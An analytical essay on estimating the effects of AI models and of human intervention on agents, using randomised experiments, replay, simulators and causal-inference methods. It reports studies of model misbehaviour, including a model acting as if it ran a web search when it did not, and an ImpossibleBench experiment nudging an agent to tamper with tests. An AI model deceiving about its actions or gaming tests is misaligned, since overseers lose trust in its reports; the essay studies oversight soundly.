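A company that assigns models to users at random gets an unbiased comparison of the models, but randomising disrupts people's work, so these experiments tend to be small. The company also has logs, which are large but confounded, and it can rerun any model on the stored inputs without showing users the results, which is called replay. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) combines all three. It proves that a randomised experiment and replay together give the right answer for a single response, and that the log is useful only for reducing error. The proof doesn't cover agents that act over many steps, because replay can't show how users and software would have responded to an agent that behaved differently.

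### Outputs and their consequences

Their causal graph has five variables: the input X, the user's unrecorded circumstances U, the chosen model A, the model's output M and the outcome Y. X and U influence which model runs. The output depends on X and A, and the outcome depends on X, U and M. The graph has no arrow from U to M, because a model can't respond to circumstances missing from its input. It also has no arrow from A to Y, so the choice of model affects the outcome only through the model's output.

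Suppose many users ask either a large or a small model for a script that deletes old files. The large model's script makes a backup first 80% of the time, and the small model's 40% of the time. Half of the users have live systems, where a script causes harm 2% of the time with a backup and 10% without one. The other half have test systems, where neither kind of script causes harm. Users with live systems choose the large model 90% of the time, and users with test systems choose it 10% of the time. The log doesn't record which kind of system each user has.

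| Harm rate | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison in the log | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Replay, with scripts scored from the log | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Replay, with scripts scored from an experiment | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| True rate if everyone used the model | 1.8% | 3.4% |

The raw comparison makes the large model look almost five times as dangerous as the small one. Replay removes part of the problem by running both models on the same requests, which shows how often each one writes a script with a backup. The company still needs to know how often scripts with and without a backup cause harm. In the log, only 30% of the scripts without a backup ran on live systems, because most of them came from the small model, which users with live systems avoided. Their harm rate is therefore 3% in the log, but it would be 5% across all users.

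In an experiment that assigns models by coin flip, half of the scripts of each kind run on live systems. The harm rate is 5% for scripts without a backup and 1% for scripts with one. In replay, 80% of the large model's scripts have a backup and 20% don't, so its overall harm rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%.

### Five assumptions and a proof

The theorem needs the graph to be right and five further conditions to hold:

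- The experiment assigns models at random.
- Replay produces each output as often as the deployed model would, and the experiment includes outputs of the same kinds.
- The log and the experiment measure the same outcome, and a given output has the same consequences for a given user however the model was chosen.
- Once the input and the model are fixed, the user's unrecorded circumstances don't affect the output.
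- The inputs in the experiment come from the population that the company cares about.

The function r(x, m) is the average outcome among the experiment's sessions with input x and output m. We can prove in four steps that r scores outputs correctly and that replay then gives the models' values.

1. In the experiment, the model reveals nothing about U because the assignment was random. The output reveals nothing more about U once the input and model are known. So P(U | X, A, M) = P(U | X). People who received a script without a backup are as likely as anyone else to have a live system.
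2. It follows that r(x, m) = Σ_u P(u | x) × E[Y | x, m, u], which averages over the ordinary mix of users. An output has the same consequences however the model was chosen, so r(x, m) is also the average outcome of that output if everyone had to use a particular model.
3. Replay gives p(m | x, a), the probability that model a writes output m. Averaging the scores over these outputs gives E[Y | x, do(a)] = Σ_m p(m | x, a) × r(x, m).
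4. Averaging this over the inputs gives the model's overall value.

None of these steps uses the log. If an analyst used it in place of the experiment, the first step would fail, because users' circumstances influenced their choice of model.

An experiment identifies the value of every model in it without replay, because the company can compare the people assigned to each one. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore require more than is necessary when they write that identification needs both the experiment and the simulator (their name for replay). Replay makes the estimate more precise. With 1,000 randomised sessions in the example, comparing the two groups directly gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −3.6 to +0.4 percentage points, which includes zero. If the company instead uses all 1,000 sessions to score the two kinds of script, and learns from replay how often each model writes them,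 the interval is about −2.5 to −0.7. Getting the same precision without replay would take nearly five times as many sessions.

The same reasoning could extend to a model that wasn't in the experiment, as long as its outputs resemble ones scored in the experiment. Real outputs vary far more than two kinds of script, so an analyst needs a statistical model to score text that nobody in the experiment received, and its estimates can be wrong.

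Leaving out the arrow from model to outcome assumes that the model affects the outcome only through the script it writes. This assumption can also fail in practice. If people check the small model's scripts more carefully because they trust it less, the same script will do less harm when the small model wrote it.

### What the log can still add

The log has many more records than the experiment, so a biased estimate from it may still be closer to the truth than an unbiased estimate from a handful of users. Suppose an analyst mixes the two, giving the log a weight of λ. If the log's estimate has bias B and negligible sampling error, and the experiment's estimate has variance V, the average squared error is

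λ² × B² + (1 − λ)² × V

The best weight to give the log's estimate when combining it with the experiment's is λ = V / (V + B²), where V is the variance of the experiment's estimate and B is the bias of the log's. In the script example, scoring from the log understates the difference between the models by 0.9 points. With 1,000 randomised sessions, the best weight on the log is about 21%, which lowers the typical error only from 0.47 points with the experiment alone to 0.41. With 100 sessions, the best weight is 72%, and the error falls from 1.5 to 0.8 points.

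Nobody knows B. An analyst can estimate it by comparing the log with the experiment, but a small experiment measures the bias poorly, and the log is most useful when the experiment is small.

Jin and Syrgkanis compare six ways to estimate the scores. One uses only the log and another uses only the experiment. A pooled method fits both datasets together and chooses λ by how well the result predicts held-out experimental data. Others correct the log's predictions with the experiment, or use the log only to learn a compact description of the outputs and then estimate scores from that description with the experimental data.

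### The test on news summaries

The first benchmark used 48 news articles and 20 summarisation systems, with one stored summary for each combination. An AI judge rated the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four invented types of user weighted these qualities differently. The tests covered 48 settings, each run with 30 random seeds. The settings varied the strength of confounding, the numbers of logged and randomised records, and the formula that turned ratings into a reward.

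The measure was regret, the average reward lost by using the recommended system for each article instead of the best one. Under the simpler reward formula, the results were:

| Logged and randomised records | Log only | Experiment only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 20 | 0.0128 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 and 200 | 0.0128 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 and 20 | 0.0123 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 and 200 | 0.0123 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

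With 2,000 logged records, the log-only method beat an experiment with 20 labels and almost matched one with 200. The difference in regret between the log-only method and the 200-label experiment, 0.0007 in the second row, is too small to interpret. The experiment-only method never uses the log, so its regret with 20 labels should differ between the first and third rows only by chance. That difference is 0.0030, over four times as large. Each seed's recommendations were tested on only about ten articles.

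The log-only method has several advantages here over a raw comparison of models in a log. It scores individual summaries rather than systems, and the benchmark supplies every system's summary of every article. Its scores can also be somewhat biased without changing which system ranks first. And one of the six levels had no confounding.

The reward formula probably helped too. Under the simpler formula, a good summary gets a fairly high reward from every type of user, so it matters little who rated it. The second formula makes each type's reward depend almost entirely on its top priority, with a steep threshold. With it, average regret was 0.0376 for the experiment alone, 0.0423 for the pooled method and 0.0477 for the log alone. Harm from an agent probably resembles this second case more closely, because the same command can be harmless for one user and disastrous for another.

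Jin and Syrgkanis also ran a version with invented rewards, so they knew the true answers. With 20,000 logged records and 20 randomised ones, the pooled method did best at every level of confounding. With 100 randomised records, the experiment alone did best whenever there was any confounding. Judging by the published margins, at the three highest levels of confounding the log-only method made worse recommendations with 20,000 records than with 2,000. The differences are small, but their direction is what one would expect if a larger log brings the estimate closer to the wrong answer.

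### The test on bug fixes

The second benchmark used SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software issues that people have checked, and a public collection of patches (proposed fixes) written by coding agents. The reward depended on whether a patch fixed the bug, how large it was, how localised its changes were, and how closely it kept to the issue. The researchers varied the weight on fixing the bug from 0 to 1, and used 2,000 logged records and 100 randomised ones.

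When fixing the bug had a weight of 0 in the reward, the method that learns a compact description of patches from the log did best, with regret 0.0039 lower than the better of the log-only and pooled methods. It matched the better of those two at a weight of 0.25, and its regret was 0.0415 higher at a weight of 1. The description consisted of patch statistics, which predicted 35% of the variation in the reward at a weight of 0 but only 8% at a weight of 1, because a small, tidy patch can easily fail to fix the bug.

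A company would have the same problem if it used its log to learn features such as whether commands ran without error, and then relied on a small experiment to relate those features to harm. The experiment can't recover information about harm that the features leave out.

The good results for log-based methods at high weights are less encouraging than they look, because whether a patch passes its tests doesn't depend on who asked for it. Users' choices could therefore bias the scores only through how much each type of user values a fix. Most of the differences between the leading methods were also tiny, and the paper reports 30 seeds in one place and 10 in another.

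In both benchmarks, the researchers drew the "log" and the "experiment" from the same stored pool of outputs. A formula chose the models for the log, and outcomes in the log and the experiment came from the same scores. This setup guaranteed several of the theorem's assumptions. In a real deployment, those assumptions might fail because users behave differently in the experiment or the company measures harm differently. Jin and Syrgkanis present the benchmarks as comparisons of estimation methods, not tests of the theorem, and say that deployment decisions still call for a live randomised trial.

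### Replay without an experiment

No experiment is needed if a grader can recognise the harm in the response itself, because the user's circumstances then don't affect the outcome. OpenAI uses replay this way to forecast how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took stored ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, had the new model write the next response, and graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations.

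When a kind of disallowed content, such as sexual or hateful text, became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for a standard set of difficult prompts. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour tracked, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts of the rates themselves were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, although they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

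The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the results with its responses to conversations from GPT-5.2. The rates from its own conversations should have matched the production rates, so any gap had to come from the replay setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

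Replaying a deployed model on its own log takes few resources, and any developer could do it. It tests whether replay produces outputs as often as the deployed model would, an assumption that is easy to take for granted.

### Why replay fails over many turns

Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their theorem to a single response from a model with no memory of earlier exchanges. In a longer session, circumstances that the log leaves out affect the user's next message, which in turn affects the model's next output. U then affects M, which the fourth assumption rules out.

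Replaying a log with the user's stored replies can make a new agent look safer than it is. For example, the old agent might have asked whether it could delete a folder, and the user might have replied that the folder belonged to a live database. If the new agent would have deleted the folder without asking, the replay gives it a warning that it would never have received. Treating the reply as part of the input doesn't help, because the user only sent it in response to the old agent's question.

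Stored replies soon stop applying, because a different model's first command usually differs from the logged one, as Gonuguntla's restarted sessions showed. The log then holds the output of a command the new agent didn't run.

OpenAI's method avoids this by generating only the next response, but it measures the new model only in situations that the old one reached. Suppose the old agent gets into a dangerous situation in 1% of its steps and the new one in 5%, and both cause harm in a tenth of those situations. Replay would forecast a harm rate of 0.1% per step for the new agent, but the true rate would be 0.5%. This may matter little for chats, since Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary tests that simulated several turns. For agents, the path through a session probably matters more, because their earlier actions can change files and databases.

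### Simulating the environment

The alternative is to simulate how the environment would respond to the new agent. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff used Codex. A language model simulated the software tools' responses. It had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. If a command needed only the code, the simulator could run it and return the real result.

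Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to guessing. But a realistic response can still be wrong. For instance, the simulator might report that a deletion succeeded when the real system would have refused it. Replaying GPT-5.4 in the simulator produced rates of misbehaviour similar to its real ones, which is better evidence. This replay doesn't test forecasts for a new model, though, and the researchers note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path.

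Liu and colleagues, whose comparison of classical estimators appeared earlier, trained a simulator entirely on logged sessions. It encodes each response from the environment as a list of 64 numbers. It predicts the next response by starting with random noise and gradually removing it, guided by the history and the agent's latest action. The agent reads the predicted response and acts, and the two alternate until the session ends. Another component predicts the agent's score.

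The simulator ranked agents well. Its average rank correlation with their real performance was 0.82 over six comparisons, and the lowest was 0.67. But these figures are imprecise because they come from the same small sets of agents as the earlier comparison. The 95% interval for the lowest correlation runs from −0.91 to 1.00. In another comparison, individual runs gave correlations from −0.50 to 1.00.

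The simulator's scores were far from the real success rates. On one set of household tasks, real success rates ranged from 25% for the best agent to 0% for one that acted at random, but the simulator estimated 79.2% and 77.8% for those two. One likely reason is that the researchers repeated successful sessions five times in the training data. A simulator like this might help a company decide which agents to test first, but it couldn't show that an agent's harm rate is below some limit.

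The simulator also favours responses after which the agent under evaluation would be likely to continue as in the logged sessions. Suppose a command is equally likely to succeed or fail, and the agent would give the logged next action a probability of 0.9 after a success and 0.3 after a failure. At full strength, this steering would make the command succeed 75% of the time, although real software's responses don't depend on what the agent would do next. The paper argues that steering recovers the agent's real sessions if the simulator has learned the log perfectly, but the proof drops the logging policy's probabilities, and the result doesn't hold in general.

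Steering improved the rankings. Without it, the correlation on an online shopping benchmark fell from 0.90 to 0.30. But steering could be a serious flaw for safety, because it could make unexpected tool failures rarer, and Williams and colleagues observe that these failures often lead models to misbehave.

### When a simulator inherits confounding

A simulator learned from a log can also inherit the log's confounding. Liu and colleagues' tests don't address this, because the agents in their logs were language models that acted only on the recorded history. Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, show that a simulator can learn the true effects of actions from logs like these. If the logged decision-maker also used hidden information, the log alone doesn't determine those effects.

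They illustrate this with a door, a light and two buttons. The light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind person should press A, which works 60% of the time. Someone who can see the colours always presses the correct button. If the log of that person's presses leaves out the colour, a simulator trained on it would learn that both buttons always open the door.

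Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, express the problem as a formula. If z is the hidden information, a simulator trained on the log learns

P(next | x, a) = Σ_z P(next | x, a, z) × P(z | x, a)

For a new policy that can't see z, the last term should be P(z | x). The simulator instead averages over the circumstances in which the old decision-maker chose action a. In the earlier approval example, a simulator trained without task type would produce harm in 2.4% of automatic sessions, but the true rate would be 4.5% if everyone were on automatic.

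Human review can make a simulator underestimate danger in the same way. Suppose half of an agent's delete commands would destroy live data, and a reviewer who can identify them blocks 90% of the destructive ones and approves everything else. About 9% of the delete commands that run will destroy live data. If a company used a simulator trained on those results to decide whether to remove the reviewer, it would expect 9% of delete commands to destroy live data, when the real figure would be 50%.

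The simplest remedy is to record the missing information. If the person at the door calls out the colour, and sometimes presses each button under each colour, an observer can work out how often each button would open the door for someone who can't see the light. Similarly, a reviewer can supply the information a company's simulator is missing by noting when a command affects live data, but this only works if some of those commands still run. Running commands on a copy of the real system, as OpenAI's simulator sometimes does, also avoids the problem if the copy includes whatever the reviewer knew about.

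When the information is gone, proxies for it can help somewhat. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use proxies to correct a simulator's reward predictions, but its predictions of what happens next are still averaged over the old decision-maker's choices.

Gasse and colleagues instead add a small amount of experimental data. They fit one model, with a hidden variable, to both the log and the experiment, and require that the hidden variable has no influence on actions in the experiment. They prove that with enough logged data this does at least as well as using the experiment alone, and they demonstrate it on toy problems. The log helps by ruling out some answers. In the door example, the person pressed A and the door opened in 60% of all logged attempts, so button A must work at least 60% of the time no matter who presses it. The experiment then only has to estimate the rate within a narrower range.

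## Does stepping in during an agent's work prevent harm?

People can interrupt an agent, correct it or take over at any point in a session. They mostly do this when something looks wrong, so sessions with an intervention tend to end worse than sessions without one, even if intervening helps. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because in medicine an indication is a reason to give a treatment. *Semiparametric efficient estimation of structural nested mean models with irregularly spaced observations* (2018) explains that sicker patients are more likely to get the active treatment.

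Researchers can avoid confounding by choosing at random, at each step, whether to intervene. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues did this with three benchmarks in *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026). They found that reviewing certain kinds of action improved small agents' results on simulated tasks. Their tests of review measured task success, so they don't show that review prevents harm.

### Why interventions look harmful in a log

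Suppose a company logs 10,000 sessions, and the agent gets into visible trouble in 2,000 of them. Users step in during 75% of those 2,000 sessions and 5% of the others. Stepping in halves the chance of harm in both groups.

| | User stepped in | User did not step in |
|---|---|---|
| Visible trouble | 150 harmful of 1,500 (10%) | 100 harmful of 500 (20%) |
| No visible trouble | 2 harmful of 400 (0.5%) | 76 harmful of 7,600 (1%) |
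| All sessions | 152 harmful of 1,900 (8.0%) | 176 harmful of 8,100 (2.2%) |

In the last row, sessions where the user stepped in are nearly four times as likely to end in harm as sessions where the user did not. This reverses when both columns are reweighted to match the mix of troubled and untroubled sessions in the whole log. After reweighting, 2.4% of sessions would end in harm if users always stepped in, and 4.8% if they never did. But the analyst can make this correction only if the log records what trouble there was before the user reacted.

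Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent and asked why they had intervened. Users often stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing, was repeating itself, or had ignored a requirement such as a price limit. Some took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they might not be able to undo, especially on tasks they remembered failing before. A log of the current session would not show those earlier failures.

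Measuring outcomes by task success can also make a helpful interruption look like a failure. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions in SWE-chat with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common failures was a user interrupting and ending the session before the agent had delivered anything useful. If the user had interrupted to stop the agent from deleting a database, the interruption would have prevented harm, but the session would still have a low rating for task success.

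Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 coding sessions and counted a misalignment only if the developer pushed back against it in the conversation. They found 16,118 this way, which is a reasonable method for collecting clear examples of failure. They report that 91.49% of the visible resolutions required an explicit correction from the user. That figure doesn't show whether correcting an agent works better than leaving it alone, because the data exclude failures that nobody objected to. A fall in the number of interventions, like the one Anthropic reported among its own staff, doesn't show this either, since people may be paying less attention.

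### When one intervention changes the next

In the example above, each user made a single decision. During a long session, an early intervention affects what the agent does next, and those actions affect whether anyone steps in again. The log then contains events that are both a result of the earlier intervention and a reason for the later one.

Suppose that in another 10,000 sessions, a coin flip decides whether someone reviews the agent's plan at the start. Halfway through, the agent is in trouble in 20% of the sessions with an early review and 60% of those without one. Users then choose to step in during 80% of the troubled sessions and 20% of the rest. In troubled sessions, stepping in lowers the chance of harm from 30% to 10%. In the rest, the chance of harm is 2% either way.

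| | User stepped in midway | User did not step in midway |
|---|---|---|
| No early review, trouble | 240 harmful of 2,400 (10%) | 180 harmful of 600 (30%) |
| No early review, no trouble | 8 harmful of 400 (2%) | 32 harmful of 1,600 (2%) |
| Early review, trouble | 80 harmful of 800 (10%) | 60 harmful of 200 (30%) |
| Early review, no trouble | 16 harmful of 800 (2%) | 64 harmful of 3,200 (2%) |

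An analyst who doesn't account for trouble in a session will underestimate how much harm users prevent by stepping in midway. Without an early review, harm occurred in 8.9% of the sessions where users stepped in and 9.6% of those where they didn't, so stepping in appears to have almost no benefit. With an early review, the rates were 6.0% and 3.6%, so stepping in appears to increase harm.

If no user stepped in midway, the early review would lower harm from 18.8% to 7.6%, entirely by preventing trouble. Comparing only sessions that were equally in trouble hides this benefit and makes the review look useless, because the first and third rows of the table have the same harm rates, and so do the second and fourth. *Estimating the causal effect of a time-varying treatment on time-to-event* (Lok, Gill and colleagues, 2003) describes the same difficulty in medicine, where the patient characteristics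 that guide later treatment may also reflect the effects of earlier treatment.

Adjustment can also make it look as if there is an effect when there is none. Suppose half of all codebases are fragile, which the log doesn't record. Work on a fragile codebase always runs into trouble, and 10% of it ends in harm. Work on a sturdy codebase runs into trouble only if there is no early review, and 2% of it ends in harm. Early review doesn't change either rate of harm. But among sessions that run into trouble, all of those with an early review involve fragile code, while only half of those without one do. The rates of harm are therefore 10% with an early review and 6% without, so comparing only these sessions makes early review look harmful.

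### The g-formula and marginal structural models

The statistician James Robins worked out methods for this problem from the 1980s onwards. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the first of them, the g-formula, to a paper of 1986. It follows the order in which things happened. For an early decision a₁, a midway state l and a midway decision a₂,

harm rate under a₁ and a₂ = Σ_l P(l | a₁) × P(harm | a₁, l, a₂)

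With no intervention at either point, this gives 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 2% = 18.8%. The result is 7.6% with only the early review, 6.8% with only the midway intervention, and 3.6% with both. The formula weights trouble by how often it would occur under each early decision, so the result includes the benefit of preventing trouble.

In a longer session, the analyst estimates how the state changes at each step, then simulates many sessions under the chosen rule, as *A Perspective on Individualized Treatment Effects Estimation from Time-series Health Data* (2024) explains. An agent's state includes files, web pages and everything in the conversation, rather than the few blood measurements that might describe a patient, so the g-formula requires a simulator like those discussed earlier. A simulator trained on a confounded log can inherit the confounding. Robins also found that estimated versions of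 the formula could wrongly show an effect where none existed. This weakness, known as the null paradox, led him to develop other methods.

One of these, the marginal structural model, doesn't require a model of how the state changes. It applies inverse propensity weighting to the whole sequence of decisions, with each propensity depending on the history before that decision. In the example, a troubled session had a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 probability of receiving no intervention at either point, so each such session gets a weight of 10. For an untroubled session, the probability was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which gives a weight of 2.5. The estimated harm rate with no interventions is then (180 × 10 + 32 × 2.5) / 10,000 = 18.8%, as before.

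*A review and evaluation of standard methods to handle missing data* (2019) describes the result of such weighting as a pseudo-population in which treatment no longer depends on the confounders, much as in a randomised trial. The analyst can then fit a simple model of harm with only the interventions as inputs, such as one where each extra review lowers harm by a fixed amount. But the weights multiply over the steps, so long sessions reduce the effective sample size, as they do in off-policy evaluation.

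The g-formula needs a log detailed enough to predict how a session develops, while a marginal structural model needs one detailed enough to predict when people step in. Both methods also require the log to record, before each decision about whether to step in, every shared cause of the interventions and the outcome. If a user knows that a server is live and the log doesn't show it, this condition fails at every step where that knowledge affects the decision.

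Logs also provide little information about the steps where nobody intervened. The user may have checked the action and accepted it, or may not have been watching. Asking users afterwards may not settle this, because *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people that users' oversight often lapsed without their noticing. Some oversight also happens before the agent acts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers set limits in advance and planned work together with the agent, as well as watching it and reviewing the results. A user who never intervened during a session might therefore have been more careful than one who did.

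### A coin flip at every step

If a coin flip decides whether to intervene, researchers don't need to work out people's reasons for intervening. Health researchers call a study that randomises each participant repeatedly a micro-randomised trial. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), for example, students in a psychotherapy class practised with an AI simulation, and after each session the software assigned one of four follow-up activities with equal probability.

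Sawarni and colleagues adapted this design to agents. When an agent proposes a tool call, their software freezes the proposal, records the history so far, and randomly assigns the call either to run directly or to be checked by a reviewer first. The agent then continues, and each new proposal is randomized in the same way. The agent's hidden state can't affect the assignment, though it may affect the agent's later actions and the final outcome.

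Write h for the history up to a decision and π for the rule that governs later interventions. The effect of one intervention is

b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h]

where Y(1; π) is the final outcome if someone intervenes now and follows π afterwards, and Y(0; π) is the outcome if nobody intervenes now. The team estimated three quantities based on this idea, which they illustrate with an agent that proposes to cancel a customer's order:

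- *The effect of one review when later reviews stay random.* This compares reviewing the cancellation with not reviewing it, while coin flips go on deciding about everything that follows.
- *The effect of one review when no others follow.* This makes the same comparison, but every later action runs without review.
- *The gain from a whole policy.* This compares a rule such as "review every proposed cancellation" with never reviewing anything.

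The three can differ a lot. In the earlier example, suppose a coin flip also decided whether to intervene midway. The early review would then lower harm by 7.2 percentage points, from 12.8% to 5.6%. With no midway intervention, it lowers harm by 11.2 points. Intervening at both points lowers harm by 15.2 points compared with never intervening. That is much less than the sum of their separate effects (11.2 and 12.0 points), because an early review leaves fewer problems to fix later.

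### What each estimate has to assume

| Quantity | Estimator | Modelling assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One review, later ones random | Augmented inverse propensity weighting | None |
| One review, none later | Structural nested mean model | The model correctly describes how the effect varies with the history |
| Whole policy against never reviewing | Structural nested mean models, one per policy | The same, for each policy |

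All three also assume that one run doesn't affect another, and that a decision has the same outcome whether a coin flip or a rule determines it.

Augmented inverse propensity weighting is the doubly robust estimator from earlier, applied to the difference between review and no review. Because the propensity is exactly one half, each decision gets the score

D = m₁ − m₀ + 2A(Y − m₁) − 2(1 − A)(Y − m₀)

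Here A is 1 if the coin came up "review" and 0 otherwise, Y is the final outcome, and m₁ and m₀ are the predicted outcomes with and without review. For example, the average score over all proposed cancellations estimates the effect of reviewing a cancellation. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the propensities are known. The researchers predicted each run's outcomes with models fitted to other runs, so that no run could influence its own predictions.

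The estimate is robust, but it describes a system that reviews half of all proposals at random, which few companies would want to run. In principle, the same data also show what happens without later reviews, because in some runs no later proposal is selected for review. With ten later proposals, however, that happens in only 1 run in 1,024.

A structural nested mean model also uses the other runs. The analyst assumes a formula for how a review's effect depends on the history, such as a set amount for each type of tool plus an adjustment if there was an earlier error. To estimate these amounts by a procedure called g-estimation, the analyst subtracts the estimated effects of later reviews from each run's outcome. If the formula is right, what remains should depend on the current coin flip only through the current review's effect, and this condition is enough to determine the amounts. To evaluate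 a policy, the analyst takes each run's outcome, adds the effect of every review that the policy would have required but that didn't happen, and subtracts the effect of every review that happened but that the policy wouldn't have required.

If the formula is wrong, the confidence intervals may miss the true effect more often than they should. For the ToolSandbox benchmark, the researchers also chose part of the formula after seeing how well different versions behaved, and their intervals don't account for this choice.

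### Reviewing a shop assistant

In the first benchmark, τ-bench Retail, a customer-service agent handles account and order requests from simulated customers. Sawarni and colleagues ran two agents ten times on each of 114 original tasks and 114 variants, for 2,280 runs per agent. One agent used GPT-5 nano and the other Claude Haiku 5.5, both small models. The reviewer, a third model called GPT-6 Luna, could approve a proposal, replace it with another call, or suggest a question for the customer.

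For GPT-5 nano, review raised the task success rate both for calls that look up information and for calls that change it. The 95% intervals for the effect were above zero for cancelling orders and changing the items in them, but included zero for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-ups had an average effect close to zero, but reviewing look-ups of account details had a positive effect. A company that saw only the average might stop reviewing look-ups altogether and lose that benefit.

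The researchers also tested the policy estimates directly. They chose nine policies, each reviewing one family of calls, and ran GPT-5 nano 456 times under each policy. For all nine, the model-based and direct estimates were both positive and their intervals overlapped. The direct estimate fell inside the model-based interval for eight. The direct tests took 4,104 new runs, while the model-based estimates all came from the same 2,280 runs.

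This is the best evidence that the modelling assumptions caused no serious errors here, but the check would miss moderate ones. If about half of all runs succeed, a comparison between two sets of 456 independent runs has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. The check also covers only one agent on one benchmark, and the formula might fit another agent less well.

### Reviewing a phone assistant

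In ToolSandbox, agents manage settings, contacts, messages and reminders on a simulated phone. Each of the two agents ran 129 scenarios in eight variants, three times each, for a total of 3,096 runs. The outcome was a score for how closely a run met the task's requirements, with partial credit. The researchers reported effects for 49 overlapping groups of calls, from broad capabilities to single tools.

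When later reviews were random, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to time and calculation tools raised the score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing calls to one of these tools, which turns a date into a timestamp, raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The agent seldom used another, which converts seconds into hours and minutes, so the intervals for that tool included both large losses and large gains.

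The timestamp result is only a lead to follow up. If review had no effect on any group, we would still expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero by chance. A standard correction for 49 comparisons would widen the timestamp interval to roughly −2.6 to 16.4. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals don't account for multiple comparisons and suggest testing the chosen tools again in a separate trial.

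The intervals in both benchmarks are also calculated as if every run were independent. Because the runs repeat a limited set of tasks, the intervals are probably too narrow for applying the results to new tasks.

### When an intervention is an attack

Of the three benchmarks, only the third, ImpossibleBench, had a safety violation as its outcome, and its intervention was meant to cause harm. An agent using Qwen3.5 Flash worked on coding problems, some with tests that contradicted each other, under instructions not to tamper with the tests. After each failed attempt, a coin flip decided whether the agent received a neutral note or one encouraging it to break this rule. The outcome was whether the researchers detected a violation by the end of the run. They ran 1,236 episodes and analysed the 1,218 with a recorded outcome.

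| When the note arrived | Increase in violations (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth, with one attempt left | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than half of the tests passing | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% of the tests passing, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The agent seems to have been most vulnerable when it was close to finishing. The difference between the last two rows is fairly secure. The 6.1-point difference between the first and fifth attempts is less certain. If the two estimates are treated as independent, its interval runs from about −1 to 13, which includes zero.

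The coin flips decided which note the agent received but not how far it had got, so we also can't use them to explain why the effects differ. Runs that reach a fifth failure exclude those in which the agent had already solved the problem, reported the faulty tests or broken the rule, so the later group contains different problems and behaviour. A company could use these results to decide where to watch an agent most closely, but not to conclude that giving it more attempts would make it safer.

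### When stepping in makes things worse

A company might intervene only when a run looks likely to fail. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor on past runs labeled in hindsight for whether they needed intervention. When the monitor stopped a coding agent's runs early, it saved 34% of the tokens, but it also stopped about 14% of the runs that should have continued. This is useful for saving money on runs that are unlikely to succeed. But the label depends on how a run went without intervention, so it doesn't show whether a correction would have made the run succeed.

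Predicting an agent's failure accurately does not always help prevent it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure in agents' runs. When it compared an example from a failing run with one from a successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When the model predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, this cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Another agent's results barely changed.

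Random interventions showed that bad timing was not the main cause of the losses. A third agent, Qwen-3-8B, succeeded 57.0% of the time when left alone, 48.3% when the software intervened at a random 20% of steps, and 41.7% at a random 50%. Interventions based on the prediction model led to 51.0% success, close to the 49.0% from random ones at the same rate. On these questions, all the losses came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately.

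Vasudev and colleagues reduce the question to three numbers: the share of runs that fail without intervention (p), the share of those failures that intervening rescues (r), and the share of successes that it ruins (d). The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d

so intervening helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, p was 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold was therefore about 82%, which correctly predicted that intervening would help. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version raised success by 2.8 points. Only about a tenth of the pilot's runs had succeeded without intervention, so the estimate of d is rough. Both r and d also include luck, since rerunning an agent with no intervention changes some results too.

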